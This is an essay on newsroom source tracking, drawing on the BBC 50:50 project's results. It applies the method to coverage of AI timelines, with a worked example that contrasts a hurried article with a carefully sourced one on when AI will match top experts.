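Source tracking means recording who appears in each story and totalling the results every month. It can show a newsroom when 40 reasonable choices have added up to the same few names, a pattern no single reporter can see. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that their outlet records the gender of its sources because "you always end up going back to certain people".

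The BBC's 50:50 project is the best-documented scheme. According to the EBU's *How the 50:50 project promotes gender equality* (2022), it began in 2017 on one news programme, Outside Source, whose team counted the men and women it put on air. The method spread to other teams by word of mouth before the director-general made it official. Many departments had assumed they were doing well, and Lara Joannides, who led the project, warned that "even if you think you are doing well, you probably aren't".

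The BBC publishes results for March, its challenge month. *More BBC news teams reach equal on-air gender representation despite Covid-19 crisis* (Tobitt, 2020) reported the results of the second challenge month. FIPP's *Latest BBC 5050 Project results reveal significant progress on gender equality* (2021) and Digital Content Next covered the next two. Digital Content Next also reported on ABC News in Australia, which borrowed the BBC's method.

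| Who counted | When | Reached 50% women | When they joined | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 BBC teams | March 2020 | About 67% | 34% | Tobitt |
| BBC, 578 datasets | March 2021 | 70% | Not given | FIPP |
| BBC teams | March 2022 | 61% | 35% | Digital Content Next |
| ABC News teams, Australia | One March during the pandemic | 75% | 29% | Digital Content Next |

The share of teams at parity roughly doubled after they began counting, and it rose even more at ABC. This is the only measured result for any of the practices here. It is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that counting caused the change, because the teams volunteered and there was no comparable group that didn't count. Teams are also probably at their best during a challenge month.

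The share of teams at parity fell from 70 to 61 percent between 2021 and 2022. Newer teams may have pulled the total down, since 69 percent of teams that had counted for at least four years reached parity in 2022. That figure may be high partly because teams that found counting hopeless dropped out before their fourth year.

FIPP's *BBC 50:50 Project sees strong progress on disability and ethnicity representation* (2022) reports that 750 BBC teams had adopted the method by then. After 18 months of also counting disabled contributors, the share of teams that met their disability target had risen by 35 percentage points. The share that met their ethnicity target rose by only 7 points, so the effect of counting seems to vary greatly with what a team counts.

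It also matters who does the counting. BBC teams counted who appeared on their own programmes and could change the next booking. UN Women's *Half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025) describes the Global Media Monitoring Project, the world's longest-running study of women in the news, in which outside researchers do the counting. Women still make up only 26 percent of the people in the news worldwide.

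For AI coverage, a useful spreadsheet would record each source's gender and employer, whether they build AI or study it, and whether they think transformative AI is coming. The last column is the most relevant to representing proponents and critics, and the hardest to fill in because the reporter has to ask.

Equal numbers of men and women are a sensible target for sources because each group is about half of the population. The same target would be a poor one for proponents and critics, since no survey gives the right proportion and quoting one of each would create false balance in every story. Counting proponents and critics is more useful for checking coverage. An editor who found that 80 percent of the sources on transformative AI expected it within five years could compare that with expert surveys and look into any difference.

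Small totals can look lopsided by chance. If a reporter chose between two equally common kinds of source by tossing a coin, the split among 30 quotations would fall between 10–20 and 20–10 about 19 times in 20. At three quotations a story, it would take at least ten stories for the totals to be informative. Counting will also tempt some editors to choose sources just to balance the totals, which is a good reason to review them every few months rather than story by story.

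### One story, written twice

In early December 2026, an editor wants an 800-word article on when AI will match top experts, with room for three quotations. The table shows what a reporter might do with an hour available, and what the same reporter might do after adopting the practices above.

| | In a hurry | With the practices |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Is superintelligence coming? | When will AI outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job? |
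| First quotation | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer: "Superintelligence is arriving" | A member of Lifland's group, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028 |
| Second quotation | Hinton: Congress has "maybe a year" left to act | Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040 |
| Third quotation | Gary Marcus: "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" | An economist, recommended by other economists, who doubts that firms would hand over the work so soon |
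| Other experts | Nothing | One paragraph on the spread of forecasts |

The hurried reporter can write this story without calling anyone, because all three remarks are already in print. Each is accurate and each speaker is well known. The reader learns that two eminent people are worried and a third thinks it is nonsense, but nobody in the story says when AI will match top experts. Wang gives no date, Hinton's year is how long he thinks politicians have left, and Marcus was attacking a scenario published in April 2025. Wang and Hinton also agree about the main point, so the story quotes two people from one camp and one from the other.

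Writing the question down first also changes which number a reporter quotes. The most quotable date from Lifland's group is 2027, but that is for AI that replaces the best AI researchers. Its forecast for white-collar work is closer to the editor's question. Erdil also expects AI to transform the economy, so readers see two people on the same side whose forecasts are more than a decade apart. The economist disagrees with both about employers, a subject on which a computer scientist or a famous pessimist would not be the obvious person to call.

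The reporter asks all three about pay and investments and prints whatever bears on the forecast. A clause records that Lifland's group moved its dates back by about three years at the end of 2025 and has since moved them forward again. Then comes the paragraph that the hurried version lacks:

Forecasts differ by decades. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts from computing, economics, policy and industry when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it happens this century, the typical expert gave it a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Several prominent forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier.

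From this 65-word version, a reader learns that serious forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, that the panel's typical forecast is towards the late end, and that the panel gave it before the latest news. The reader also learns a reason for each position and can see that the disagreement is partly about machines and partly about employers.

The second version is duller, and fewer people may click on it. Wang's post can still open the story, since it is that day's news, as long as the reporter adds in the next sentence that Wang runs AI at a company that is building it and that he gave no date. The calls take the most time. Two of the three people are easy to find, but finding the third by asking economists whom they trust could take days, so a reporter with one evening can include that person only if the name is already on a list.
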